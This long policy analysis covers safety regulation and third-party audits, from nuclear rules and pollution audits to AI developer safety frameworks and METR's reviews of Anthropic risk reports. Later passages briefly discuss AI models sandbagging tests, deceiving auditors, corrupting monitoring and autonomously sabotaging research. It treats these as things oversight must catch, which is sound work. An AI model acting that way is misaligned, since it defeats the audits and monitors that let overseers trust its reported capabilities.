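A task force of senior NRC staff reported in July 2011 that continuing to run American plants posed no imminent danger, but it described the rules for events beyond the design basis as a patchwork that had grown one problem at a time. It recommended defining adequate protection more coherently and having plants re-evaluate their earthquake and flood hazards with current knowledge, then again every ten years.

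On 12 March 2012 the NRC issued three orders:

- Every plant needed a plan and equipment for keeping its reactors and spent fuel cool through a long loss of power. Owners bought portable pumps and generators, and the industry set up two national depots that could deliver more.
- Plants with containments like those at Fukushima needed reliable vents to relieve the pressure.
- Every plant needed better instruments to show the water level in the pools that hold used fuel.

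The NRC issued the first two orders as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to weigh their cost. It exempted the third from the backfit rule. Within a year, the new information from Japan had therefore overcome the presumption of adequate protection for plants that had complied with the rules all along.

Later proposals were less likely to become requirements. NRC staff wanted filters on the vents to trap radioactive particles if operators had to release gas. The calculated benefits did not justify the cost, but the staff argued that the calculations left out things that were hard to quantify, including the value of another layer of defence. In 2013 the commissioners chose stronger vents without immediately requiring filters, and in 2015 they dropped the idea of filters. They also left guidelines for managing severe accidents voluntary. The task force's proposal for a re-evaluation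 every ten years never became a rule. NRC staff instead track new information about natural hazards through an internal process.

#### The 2019 rule and the dissent

Along with the 2012 orders, the NRC told every plant to re-evaluate its earthquake and flood hazards once, with modern methods. At many sites, the new estimates were higher than the design basis in at least some respects. The staff's draft of a permanent rule would have required owners to account for the new estimates in their plans for extreme events.

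In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement. Under the final rule, published that August, owners must keep the plans and equipment from the 2012 orders, but they have to protect the equipment only against natural events as large as those in the plant's design basis. An owner could therefore comply with the rule while storing a portable pump meant for a flood beyond the design basis in a building that such a flood would fill.

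Commissioners Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns, who dissented, thought the decision undid the main lesson of Fukushima. Baran objected that it let plants prepare for "old, outdated hazards" from decades ago. The majority replied that the backfit rule did not allow them to impose the requirement on every plant without showing that each one needed it. The NRC was already reviewing the new estimates site by site and could still order changes where necessary. The industry added that most owners had voluntarily allowed for the higher estimates.

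The majority's approach could protect the public just as well if the NRC follows up every site with a serious problem. It also avoids spending money at plants where a higher hazard estimate makes no practical difference. But an inspector cannot enforce a voluntary precaution, and an owner who later drops one may still comply with the rule. The dissenters' approach would have had inspectors check plants against the re-evaluated hazards.

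### The rule revision ordered in 2025

In Executive Order 14300, dated 23 May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to revise all its regulations. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the aim as refocusing the agency on encouraging new nuclear power. The order set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and called for strict limits on the NRC's power to demand design changes once construction has begun. It also required the NRC to reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation carries some cancer risk. Final rules were due by 23 November 2026.

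Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, reported in July that a 553-page proposal might be the NRC's most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation. In September the agency proposed another broad revision, covering both licensing and oversight. According to Hale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, it would apply to existing and new plants, and the NRC said it aimed to remove outdated requirements and make more use of risk estimates.

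By mid-November the NRC had announced several narrower final rules:

- On 22 October it finalised a rule that lets companies use test data from military and Energy Department demonstration reactors. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes it as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. Applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, which makes this more demanding than a bare comparison with an older product.
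- On 30 October it finalised a rule on contested licensing hearings, where outsiders can challenge an application. Newsroom America reports that the NRC expects to resolve most cases in about a year and the simplest in six months.
- On 12 November it narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts that Congress established.

#### Were the old standards too strict?

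The order's supporters think so. The order says that since 1978 the NRC has authorised only a fraction as many reactors as before, and that only two of those have entered commercial operation. It also says that a regulator which tries to eliminate trivial risks from radiation ignores the harm done by other sources of energy. This is a serious argument, because coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly from air pollution, according to Our World in Data, and a large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. If a strict rule delayed such a reactor by a year and coal filled the gap, about 200 people could die. The figure would be much lower for a modern coal plant with good filters, or if gas or solar power filled the gap.

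Supporters can also point to Fukushima. The IAEA found no early health effects from radiation among the workers or the public, while officials in Fukushima Prefecture attribute more than 2,000 deaths to the evacuation and its aftermath. Less fear of low doses might have saved some of those people.

Critics reply that strict rules are not the main reason reactors are expensive. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2020 that safety regulation was only one of several causes of rising construction costs in the United States, alongside falling productivity on building sites. The NRC itself rejected petitions in 2021 to abandon its assumption about small doses, citing advice from national and international scientific bodies. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that the industry would fail if safety were not a priority, because one serious accident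 could turn the public against it. Critics also worry about the NRC's independence. The president dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, and the Kemeny Commission had already found the NRC too inclined to nurture the industry.

People who think the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules are too strict and people who think they are too lax could both be right about different rules. The commission might demand too much protection against very small doses of radiation and too little against large floods. A general effort to loosen or tighten its regulations would then correct one mistake and make the other worse. It would be better to have someone with the time and expertise assess what each requirement costs and what danger it reduces.

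By law, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advises on the hazards of reactors and on "the adequacy of proposed safety standards". Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will now concentrate on new kinds of reactor, emerging safety issues and other matters where its expertise is most valuable. The committee's chairman supports the change, and experts who spend less time on routine applications could do better work on difficult ones. However, the tsunami height assumed at Fukushima was a routine figure in the application for an ordinary reactor, and it became an emerging safety issue only when somebody recalculated it.

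## Is an audit against a weak standard better than no audit?

Aviation, medical device and nuclear regulators can rewrite a standard that proves inadequate, though often late. An Illinois auditor cannot rewrite the developer's framework it audits against, and no official has to approve that framework. An audit against a weak framework could still make a company do the useful things it promised, but it could also persuade people that a dangerous model is safe. The Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, so the evidence on which effect is larger has to come from other industries.

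### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that audits can change what companies do comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme there has required certain heavily polluting plants to hire an outside auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the plant's air and water pollution and reports to the state regulator. As in Illinois, the company chooses and pays the auditor.

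*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this system produced largely false reports. For the study, independent engineers remeasured the pollution at plants that auditors had recently visited. The legal limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met it, but only 41% of the engineers' readings did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

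The researchers and the regulator then tried a different arrangement. Out of 473 plants, they randomly chose about half for two years of reformed audits:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the readings without warning.
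- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Under the ordinary system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The reforms cut that share by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from recruiting better auditors. The researchers could not say how much each reform contributed, because most of the reforms were introduced together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped.

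The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because of less water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that figure, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. But the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, and those plants cut their pollution most.

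This is good evidence that honest audits are better than dishonest ones, but it is not direct evidence that audits are better than no audits, because the plants in both groups were supposed to be audited. Gujarat's limits were also numerical and set by law, so a plant with an honest auditor had to clean up or risk a penalty. An AI developer in the same position could rewrite its framework.

Part of the result may carry over even if the framework is weak. Pollution fell although few plants went from failing to passing, probably because the regulator could see how far over the limit each plant was. Similarly, if an auditor reports that the invented company's model scored 74 on the virology exam but 83 with reworded questions, officials can act on those scores even if 80 is the wrong threshold. They would have nothing to act on if the auditor reported only that the company "substantially complied".

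### When companies write their own safety plans

Governments have often told companies to write and follow a safety plan, which is closer to what Illinois requires. Scholars call this management-based regulation. American meat plants, for example, must work out where contamination could enter their process, set limits at those points and keep records showing that they stayed within them.

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, collected early results from three fields:

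| Subject of the plans | Change |
|---|---|
| Contamination of meat and poultry | *Salmonella* became 10–60% less common, depending on the product |
| Chemical accidents | Damage claims in the industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997 |
| Toxic chemicals in Massachusetts | Companies' use of them fell by 41% between 1990 and 1999 |

The figures are encouraging, but they only compare conditions at two points in time, and Coglianese and Lazer warn that other causes may have contributed. The main federal rule on chemical accidents dates from 1992, so some of the fall in damage claims may have come before it. Meat plants also had to meet government limits on bacteria, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the plans.

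Later researchers made better comparisons. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on about 31,000 plants and found that those under mandatory planning rules cut their toxic releases more than others did. Later summaries of that research put the difference at about 30% and say it was no longer detectable after roughly six years. Companies may have run out of cheap improvements by then. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* followed nearly 6,500 facilities over 16 years and found that state pollution-prevention programmes reduced annual releases by 11–15%. Those programmes included more than compulsory plans, so the two estimates measure slightly different things.

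Both depend on figures that the plants reported themselves. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, when programmes increased monitoring, reported releases rose or fell depending on whether regulators could verify the reports. Given what happened in Gujarat, some of the reported reductions may not have been real.

There is less evidence about rare disasters. A regulator can count *Salmonella* samples every month, but a rule against catastrophic explosions might work well or badly for decades before anyone could tell from the accident record. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, noted in 2018 that it is difficult to establish how such rules affect catastrophic risk. They also found that regulators tend to combine such rules with specific ones about known dangers. The Illinois act has no such specific rules for AI models.

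#### Checking the plan as well as the conduct

Government inspectors were in American meat plants all the time, but they could judge only whether a plant carried out its plan, because they lacked the expertise to judge the plan's design. When the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44. At 42, the company had not fully analysed its hazards. Officials in two of the largest inspection districts thought reviewing every plan would take up to five more years.

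In Coglianese and Lazer's account, some companies want to understand their hazards but are reluctant to pay for the remedies. An inspector who checks that these companies carry out their plans will do a lot of good. Other companies have little reason to understand their hazards or pay for remedies. If nobody can judge their plans, they will tend to write ones that cost them little, and an inspector will then confirm that they are following a poor plan. A company may also leave out of its plan a hazard that an inspector would never find, especially if it would be expensive to fix.

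AI developers probably behave like the first kind of company on some risks and the second kind on others. If a model insults customers, the developer loses business, so it has its own reasons to anticipate and prevent that. A biological attack would mostly harm people who never bought the product, so the developer has weaker commercial reasons to look hard for that danger. Some developers' leaders do care about catastrophes for other reasons. But an audit that works only when leaders care is least useful at developers whose leaders don't, which is where the public most needs it.

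### Jensen Farms

In July 2011 a private auditor gave the packing plant at Jensen Farms, a cantaloupe grower in Colorado, a "superior" rating of 96 out of 100. Weeks later, the farm's melons were making people ill with listeria, a bacterial infection. Meat+Poultry's *Third-party food safety audits under scrutiny* reports 146 people infected in 28 states, 30 deaths and one miscarriage.

A committee of the House of Representatives investigated. CIDRAP's *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012) reports that the auditor had graded the plant only against basic industry standards and had not used the FDA's safety guidance. *Congressional Representatives Press FDA For Action on Third-Party Audits* (Carvajal, 2012) reports a slightly different account from members of the committee, who wrote to the FDA that the auditor had checked compliance with the agency's regulations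 but not with its guidance or the industry's best practices. In both accounts, the FDA's guidance on producing safe fruit did not count towards the score.

That advice mattered because the FDA had no specific regulations for processing cantaloupes. The farm washed its melons in water without added chlorine. FreshPlaza's *US: Cantaloupe processor largely ignored FDA guidelines, probe finds* reports the committee's view that the farm might have avoided the outbreak by following a guideline to use chlorinated water. The plant could therefore use a seriously dangerous wash without breaking a binding rule, much as the Titanic could sail with too few lifeboats.

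The audit itself was poor too. SEJ's *Inspectors Ignored FDA Guidance Before Listeria Outbreak, Report Finds* notes that the auditing company gave near-perfect marks despite finding three "major" deficiencies. A total score can hide a fatal weakness among many items that are in order, just as the average in the oximeter test hid errors on dark skin. The farm had also bought used equipment partly on the private auditor's advice, and the FDA later named that equipment as a probable factor in the outbreak. The audit process may therefore have helped create a hazard, in addition to missing one.

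Retailers often rely on such ratings to decide whether food is safe to sell. But according to Salon's *Food Facility Audits Largely Ignore FDA Guidance* (2012), a representative of an auditing company told the investigators that audits were not meant to help clients improve their food safety standards.

The public might have been safer with no audit if buyers had then asked how the farm washed its melons, but they might also have bought the melons without asking anything. The outbreak shows that a farm can get a high score despite a deadly hazard, but we can't tell from one case what buyers would have done without the score.

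### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire that started in a flat in Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block in west London, spread up the outside of the building. It killed 72 people and was Britain's worst residential fire since the Second World War, according to Specification Online's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry publishes damning Phase 2 report* (2024). During a recent refurbishment, contractors had covered the tower with panels of thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The public inquiry's second report, published in September 2024, criticised the official guidance as well as the companies that made the materials.

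#### The guidance

The law was demanding but general, requiring a building's outer walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire". Official guidance made this testable in a laboratory by advising that the outer surfaces of buildings over 18 metres tall should reach a fire rating called Class 0. A product could earn that rating through two tests in which technicians exposed the face of small samples to heat and flame. The aluminium could shield the plastic behind it in such a test, but on a burning tower the heat could reach the plastic through edges and joints.

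The inquiry concluded that Class 0 was unsuitable for judging outer walls on tall buildings, and that the government had received plenty of warning. In 2001 researchers working for the government set fire to a full-size section of wall covered with polyethylene-cored panels, and it burned violently. Officials left Class 0 in the guidance and did not publish the result. In 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, another London tower, killed six people. The coroner asked the government in 2013 to review the guidance, but it had not finished by the time of the Grenfell fire.

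#### The manufacturers

The inquiry also found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding and insulation. Arconic, which made the panels, had test results showing that they performed much worse when folded into the box-like shape used at Grenfell, but it did not give those results to the body that certified the panels. The certificate therefore stated that the panels could be regarded as having a Class 0 surface. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, passed a full-scale fire test after adding fire-resistant boards to the test wall, but did not mention the boards in its marketing.

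With the insulation, the main problem was dishonesty, because the rule itself was fairly strict. The guidance called for insulation of limited combustibility or a successful full-scale test. But much of the industry read the guidance as allowing panels on tall buildings if their surface reached Class 0, so even a completely honest manufacturer could have sold one with a polyethylene core. Stricter checks on manufacturers might have exposed Arconic's withheld results, but Class 0 would still have been a poor test.

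Campbell argues in *Compliance, Criminality, and Climate Change Policy in the Grenfell Tower Fire* that the inquiry was too severe on the manufacturers because it did not sufficiently distinguish between forms of non-compliance. How to divide the blame is therefore still disputed. The blame is also harder to divide because the local council's building inspectors approved work that did not meet the law's general requirement.

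The inquiry's most relevant finding for AI audits is that people who relied on the guidance tended to treat it as a full statement of the law, although a wall built to the guidance could still fail to resist fire adequately. The inquiry recommended that the guidance carry a clear warning about this.

### How much harm could a pass do?

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, made the general case against excessive auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). Audits had spread rapidly through British public services, and Power argued that organisations were rearranging their work to produce whatever auditors could check. Auditors were examining organisations' control systems more than the work itself, which could reassure people while giving them little information. Power relied on examples and reasoning more than on measurement, and some of the harms he suggested have better support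 than others.

#### Mistaking a pass for a finding of safety

The harm with the best evidence is that people read too much into a pass and become less careful. Food retailers relied on ratings like the one Jensen Farms received, and builders treated official guidance as if it settled whether a wall was safe. Accountants have long worried about the same problem in company audits and call it the "expectation gap". But these cases don't show how often people misread a pass or how much less careful it makes them.

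Whether an audit is worth having could depend on how much less watchful it makes outsiders, such as officials and independent testers. Take the earlier example of 1,000 planned releases, 100 of them dangerous, with a standard that covers half of the dangers and tests that detect 95% of those. Suppose that outsiders catch half of the dangerous releases that get past the company, in time to prevent harm. Suppose too that an audit makes the company act on every test result but makes outsiders less watchful.

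| | Careless company (acts on 50% of warnings) | Careful company (acts on 95% of warnings) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous releases that get past the company, without an audit | 76 | 55 |
| The same, with an audit | 53 | 53 |
| Dangerous releases that outsiders also miss, without an audit | 38 | 27 |
| Share that outsiders must still catch for the audit to help | More than 27% | More than 48% |

Auditing the careless company would still do good overall even if outsiders became much less watchful, but a drop from 50% to 47% would be enough to make auditing the careful company harmful. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies more widely. If a company already follows its own weak standard, an adherence audit can improve little, so even slight false reassurance can outweigh the benefit.

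#### Writing vaguer promises

A company that expects an auditor to check a promise has a reason to make the promise harder to break. The invented company might replace "filters that block 99% of our test questions" with "appropriate filters". Coglianese and Lazer similarly predicted that companies required to carry out their plans would obscure what their own analysis found. The incomplete hazard analyses at meat plants fit this prediction, but their staff may have lacked the skill to do better.

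Audits cannot have caused most of the vagueness in today's AI frameworks, because many were vague before any law required an audit. Anthropic's decision to allow more time between tests after missing a deadline is slightly stronger evidence of such an effect, although the company had a plausible reason. The Illinois duty might make promises vaguer, but that is still conjecture. Researchers could check by comparing companies' 2028 frameworks with their 2026 versions, though they would need to allow for other pressures, including competition and the act's penalties for misleading statements.

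#### Delaying stricter rules

Legislators may feel less need for a strict law if companies can already show them a certificate. The evidence for this is thin. The British government kept the Class 0 standard for 16 years after the alarming fire test, while companies continued to use it to sell cladding. But the inquiry put much of the blame on complacent officials and ministers' enthusiasm for cutting regulation, and it is hard to say whether the certificates contributed to the delay.

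Audits can also help bring about stricter rules. After the listeria outbreak, members of the House committee asked the FDA to regulate food audits more closely. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights sees the Illinois law as a beginning and wants other states to set substantive standards for what counts as an adequate framework. After a few years of checking frameworks, auditors could give those states evidence about which promises are empty.

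### When an audit of an AI developer would be worth having

The case for an adherence audit is strongest when the developer has made useful promises and might otherwise break them. At a company whose framework requires almost nothing, an auditor has little to enforce, and a pass mostly provides good publicity. Taken together, Gujarat, the research on company plans and the two disasters suggest that an audit of an AI developer would probably do more good than harm under these conditions:

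- **The framework contains promises that the company could clearly break.** A deadline, a test score or a named safeguard gives an auditor something to check.
- **The auditor does not depend on the company's goodwill.** Random assignment and central payment would be the closest copy of the Gujarat reforms. If the company keeps choosing its auditor, as in Illinois, surprise rechecks by someone else would help.
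- **Officials see the measurements and can act on them.** In Gujarat, the plants that faced the harshest penalties improved most.
- **The company cannot quietly weaken the framework between audits.** The auditor should compare the current version with the previous one and list every requirement that became looser.
- **Outsiders stay watchful.** A pass should not replace independent testing or excuse the developer from other duties, including any that a court might impose.

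These conditions are a judgement, since nobody has tested them on AI developers. The first and third matter most, because an audit without clear promises or consequences can produce little more than reassurance. If a company meets neither, the public would probably be better off without the audit, unless the auditor says plainly how little the audit established.

The auditor's report could prevent some of the false reassurance. For the invented company, its opening might read:

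> The company followed its framework during 2028. The auditor did not assess whether the framework keeps the risk of catastrophe acceptably low, and this report is not evidence that any model is safe. The promise of "appropriate safeguards" was too vague to check. The framework does not cover cyberattacks. The model scored 74 on the virology exam, below the threshold of 80, but scored 83 after an engineer reworded the questions. The company has no written reason for choosing 80.

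An auditor could write all of this without deciding what the threshold should be. The report would show readers that the company had kept its promises and that those promises might be too weak. It would also avoid an overall grade, such as "superior" or 96 out of 100, which people can quote without the explanation.

A warning deep in a long report would do much less good, because many people will read only the summary. Illinois could ask developers to include the auditor's whole opening statement in the summary they publish. The emergency management agency could recommend this in its guidance even before legislators made it compulsory.

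## Could the auditor judge the standard as well as adherence to it?

An auditor could evaluate a company's safety framework as well as whether the company followed it. An auditor who reports only on compliance leaves readers to judge the framework themselves. Accountants' professional rules already require them to examine a standard before agreeing to audit against it, and outside reviewers have assessed whether Anthropic's evidence supports its claim that certain risks are very low. The hardest part would be deciding how much risk is acceptable, because auditors have no special authority on that question.

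### Suitable criteria

ISAE 3000, written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the main set of international rules for accountants checking things other than company finances, such as a company's environmental record. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text of the rules, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), requires an auditor to determine that the "criteria", meaning the standard the auditor checks against, are suitable before accepting a job. If they are unsuitable and nobody can fix them, the auditor must decline unless a law requires the work. Even then, the auditor may not claim that the work complies with ISAE 3000.

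An auditor who discovers the problem later must consider withdrawing. An auditor who stays must give a qualified or adverse conclusion, or decline to give one.

American rules are similar. *AT Section 101*, from the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies (the PCAOB), ordinarily treats criteria as suitable if a group of experts wrote them through a fair process that included public comment. If the client wrote the criteria, as is clearly the case with a frontier AI framework, the auditor has to evaluate them first.

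The IAASB defines five tests of suitability in *Assurance Engagements Other Than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*. The right-hand column applies them to the invented company, whose framework relies on a virology exam and does not cover cyberattacks.

| Test | What it requires | The invented company's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The results help readers of the audit report make decisions | Doubtful, because nobody has shown that the exam score predicts help with real weapons |
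| Completeness | The criteria omit nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions | Fails if readers want to know whether the model is safe, because cyberattacks are missing |
| Reliability | Different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results | The exam passes, but "appropriate safeguards" fails |
| Neutrality | The results are free from bias | Doubtful, because the company chose 80 and profits from a high threshold |
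| Understandability | Readers can understand the results | Partly passes, because anyone can compare 74 with 80 but few people know what either score means |

Some real frameworks would also be hard to audit. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that xAI's framework did not explicitly define how the company decides to release a model, and that it allowed the benefits of a release to outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified. An auditor could hardly tell whether a particular release had broken such a rule. The PCAOB tells auditors not to take a job if the criteria are so subjective or vague that competent people could not ordinarily get similar results. The same test applies to lighter reviews that give less assurance, so an auditor could not offer one instead.

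Accountants who applied these rules strictly might have to refuse to audit large parts of today's frameworks. But the IAASB allows a narrower audit if the criteria are suitable for only one aspect of the subject. An accountant could check the virology exam and leave out "appropriate safeguards", as long as the report made the omission clear. The audit would skip the vaguest promises, which may matter most.

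These rules also may not apply to AI auditors. The Illinois act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards" without saying which, and many people who know how to test AI models are not accountants. An Illinois auditor could also argue that the criteria are the act's own requirements, since the IAASB presumes that criteria set by law are suitable unless there are signs to the contrary. That argument is reasonable for the ten topics a framework must cover but weak for the threshold of 80, which the company chose.

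### Is a complete standard an adequate one?

Whether a framework is complete depends on what the reader wants to decide, so a framework can be complete without being adequate. A framework with no section on cyberattacks is complete for a customer who only wants to know whether the company keeps its promises, because it contains all of them. But the missing section matters a great deal to an official deciding whether the model is safe to release.

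Even for the official, completeness concerns which factors the criteria cover, not how much protection they require. A threshold of 80 and a threshold of 60 cover the same factor. The PCAOB accepts that one subject can have several suitable sets of criteria. One company might measure customer satisfaction by whether it resolves every complaint, and another by how many customers buy again within three months. The client or the party responsible for the subject chooses which criteria to use. Choosing the more flattering measure of customer satisfaction does little harm, but choosing a lenient threshold for biological weapons could allow a dangerous model to pass.

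The five tests would therefore catch an omitted hazard or a vague promise, and perhaps an exam that measures the wrong thing, but probably not a clear and relevant threshold that was too high.

Two other provisions come closer to addressing whether a standard is adequate. Under the IAASB's guidance, criteria designed for a particular audit are unsuitable if they lead to a report that misleads its readers. An auditor who knew that the virology exam was useless could refuse the job on that ground. And if a law dictates the wording of the conclusion, as Illinois's does with "substantially complied", ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to consider whether readers might misunderstand it and whether an explanation would help. The auditor could naturally meet that duty with a plain warning, like the one that opens the invented company's audit report.

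### Proposals for wider AI audits

Homewood and colleagues propose reviewing only adherence, and they describe three versions of such a review. In the simplest, one of the four biggest accounting firms looks at material such as published policies and organisation charts, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't delay any release to wait for the result. In the most thorough, accountants work with AI specialists and examine the company's technical systems every year. The company then publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

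In the thorough version, the reviewer also turns the framework into a detailed list of controls and checks each one. A reviewer who defines "appropriate safeguards" as filters that stop 99% of a set of test questions has written part of the standard, and has to use some judgement about what is adequate to do so.

Brundage and colleagues would widen the auditor's job to include comparing a developer with its own policies, the law and "industry best practices". The auditor could also choose the tests instead of only checking the company's. Best practice is useful because the company under audit did not write it alone. If four competitors test their models with experienced biologists and the invented company relies on a multiple-choice exam, the auditor can report that the company is behind. But if all five use the same poor exam, the comparison won't show that the exam is poor. SaferAI gave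 even the best frameworks low scores, so matching the industry's best is not yet strong evidence of adequacy.

#### More certainty about the same claim

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Work involved and rough cost | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can still miss |
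|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months on one system; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
| 2: moderate | Several months, with internal records and staff interviews; $1 million or more | Carelessness and cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
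| 3: high | Several years, with full access to models, records and staff; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, including checks on the computer hardware; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

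Suppose the invented company claims that its model scored 74. At the first level, the auditor largely takes the company's word for how it ran the exam. At the second, the auditor repeats the exam. At the third, the auditor can also be fairly sure that the company is not internally using an undisclosed model with a score of 86. At the fourth, the auditor could confirm all this even if the company were trying hard to cheat. That would put the score almost beyond doubt, but it would not show whether 80 is the right threshold.

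From the second level up, auditors do gather evidence about the standard's adequacy while checking adherence. They look for sandbagging and attack the safeguards in ways that standard tests do not, so they might well discover that those tests miss something. Whether readers learn of it depends on what the auditor is required to report. One sample conclusion that Brundage and colleagues give for the first level is that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. One for the second level is that the company followed its release procedure. The first conclusion is less certain, but it is more useful to somebody worried about cyberattacks.

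A wider audit also reduces the risk of what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which the auditor is right about one part of a company and wrong about the whole. A company's public chatbot might be well protected while its staff use a more capable model with fewer safeguards. An auditor can fix this problem of scope by looking at more of the company, but that would not fix a bad threshold, even if the company applied it everywhere.

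### Adequacy and adherence in the EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) separates the question of whether a standard is adequate from whether a company adheres to it. The code gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter must assess its framework every 12 months once its model is on the market, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable.

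Each assessment has two parts. Under "framework adequacy", the company assesses whether its processes and measures are appropriate for its models' risks, now and over the next 12 months. Under "framework adherence", it records any breaches and the reasons for them. The invented company would have to consider whether its virology exam was still a good test, even if it had followed the rule.

But the company carries out both parts itself. It also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, though it must justify them, allow a safety margin and normally include measurable levels of capability. Under another measure, the board receives internal and, "as appropriate", external assurance that the company's risk management is adequate, but a company could argue that external assurance was not appropriate in its case. The Code also defines "best practice" as what developers of such models accept as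 best at the time, so a weakness that the whole industry shares could still count as best practice.

Companies must give the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, their unredacted frameworks and a report on each model. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would stop being true. These documents are much more useful for judging adequacy than a statement of compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces the Code's statement that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

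### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviews reports in which Anthropic argues that a particular risk is low. These reviews come closer to an adequacy audit than a check of adherence does. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to take actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic shared unredacted drafts, and METR agreed with the conclusion.

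The reviews have become more critical since. Reviewing a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had mostly presented its evidence clearly, but that the reasoning was weak in several places. METR's main disagreement was about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, meaning how likely it was to detect any bad behaviour. An auditor could make this criticism of the test itself even if the company had run it exactly as promised.

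#### A survey of 16 employees

METR's most revealing review, from May 2026, concerned the danger that an AI model could automate research and so speed up the development of dangerous technology. Anthropic argued roughly as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 cannot easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It therefore cannot fully automate AI research.
3. AI research is an early indicator for other fields, so the model cannot fully automate those either.
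4. The risk of a catastrophe by this route is therefore very low.

The model had done too well on most of the company's automated tests for them to be informative, so the first step rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the survey. The most reassuring answer to the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who put the chance at 1% or at 45% would all have chosen that answer, so the survey could not show that the chance was very low. METR also doubted that people can judge accurately how much AI affects their own work.

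Five of the 16 employees at first gave more worrying answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR thought this could bias the results, although it saw no sign of strong pressure. Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

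METR also questioned the later steps. It argued that ruling out full automation did not rule out the hazard, because progress could still become dangerously fast if AI systems ran all the experiments and humans only chose the direction of research. It added that Anthropic had not explicitly argued that AI research would be automated before dangerous work in other fields. Asked whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low, METR recorded its view as "Uncertain".

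An adherence audit could have confirmed that Anthropic ran the survey and published a report. METR instead assessed whether the survey supported the conclusion, and found the evidence "inadequate to establish" it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research.

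#### Could the reviewers have stopped a release?

METR's review could not have stopped the release of Opus 4.6, which was already on sale when the official review began on 6 March. The review came out on 8 May. The delay also affected the result, because METR could rely on months of public use that a reviewer working before the release would not have had. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report's evidence alone.

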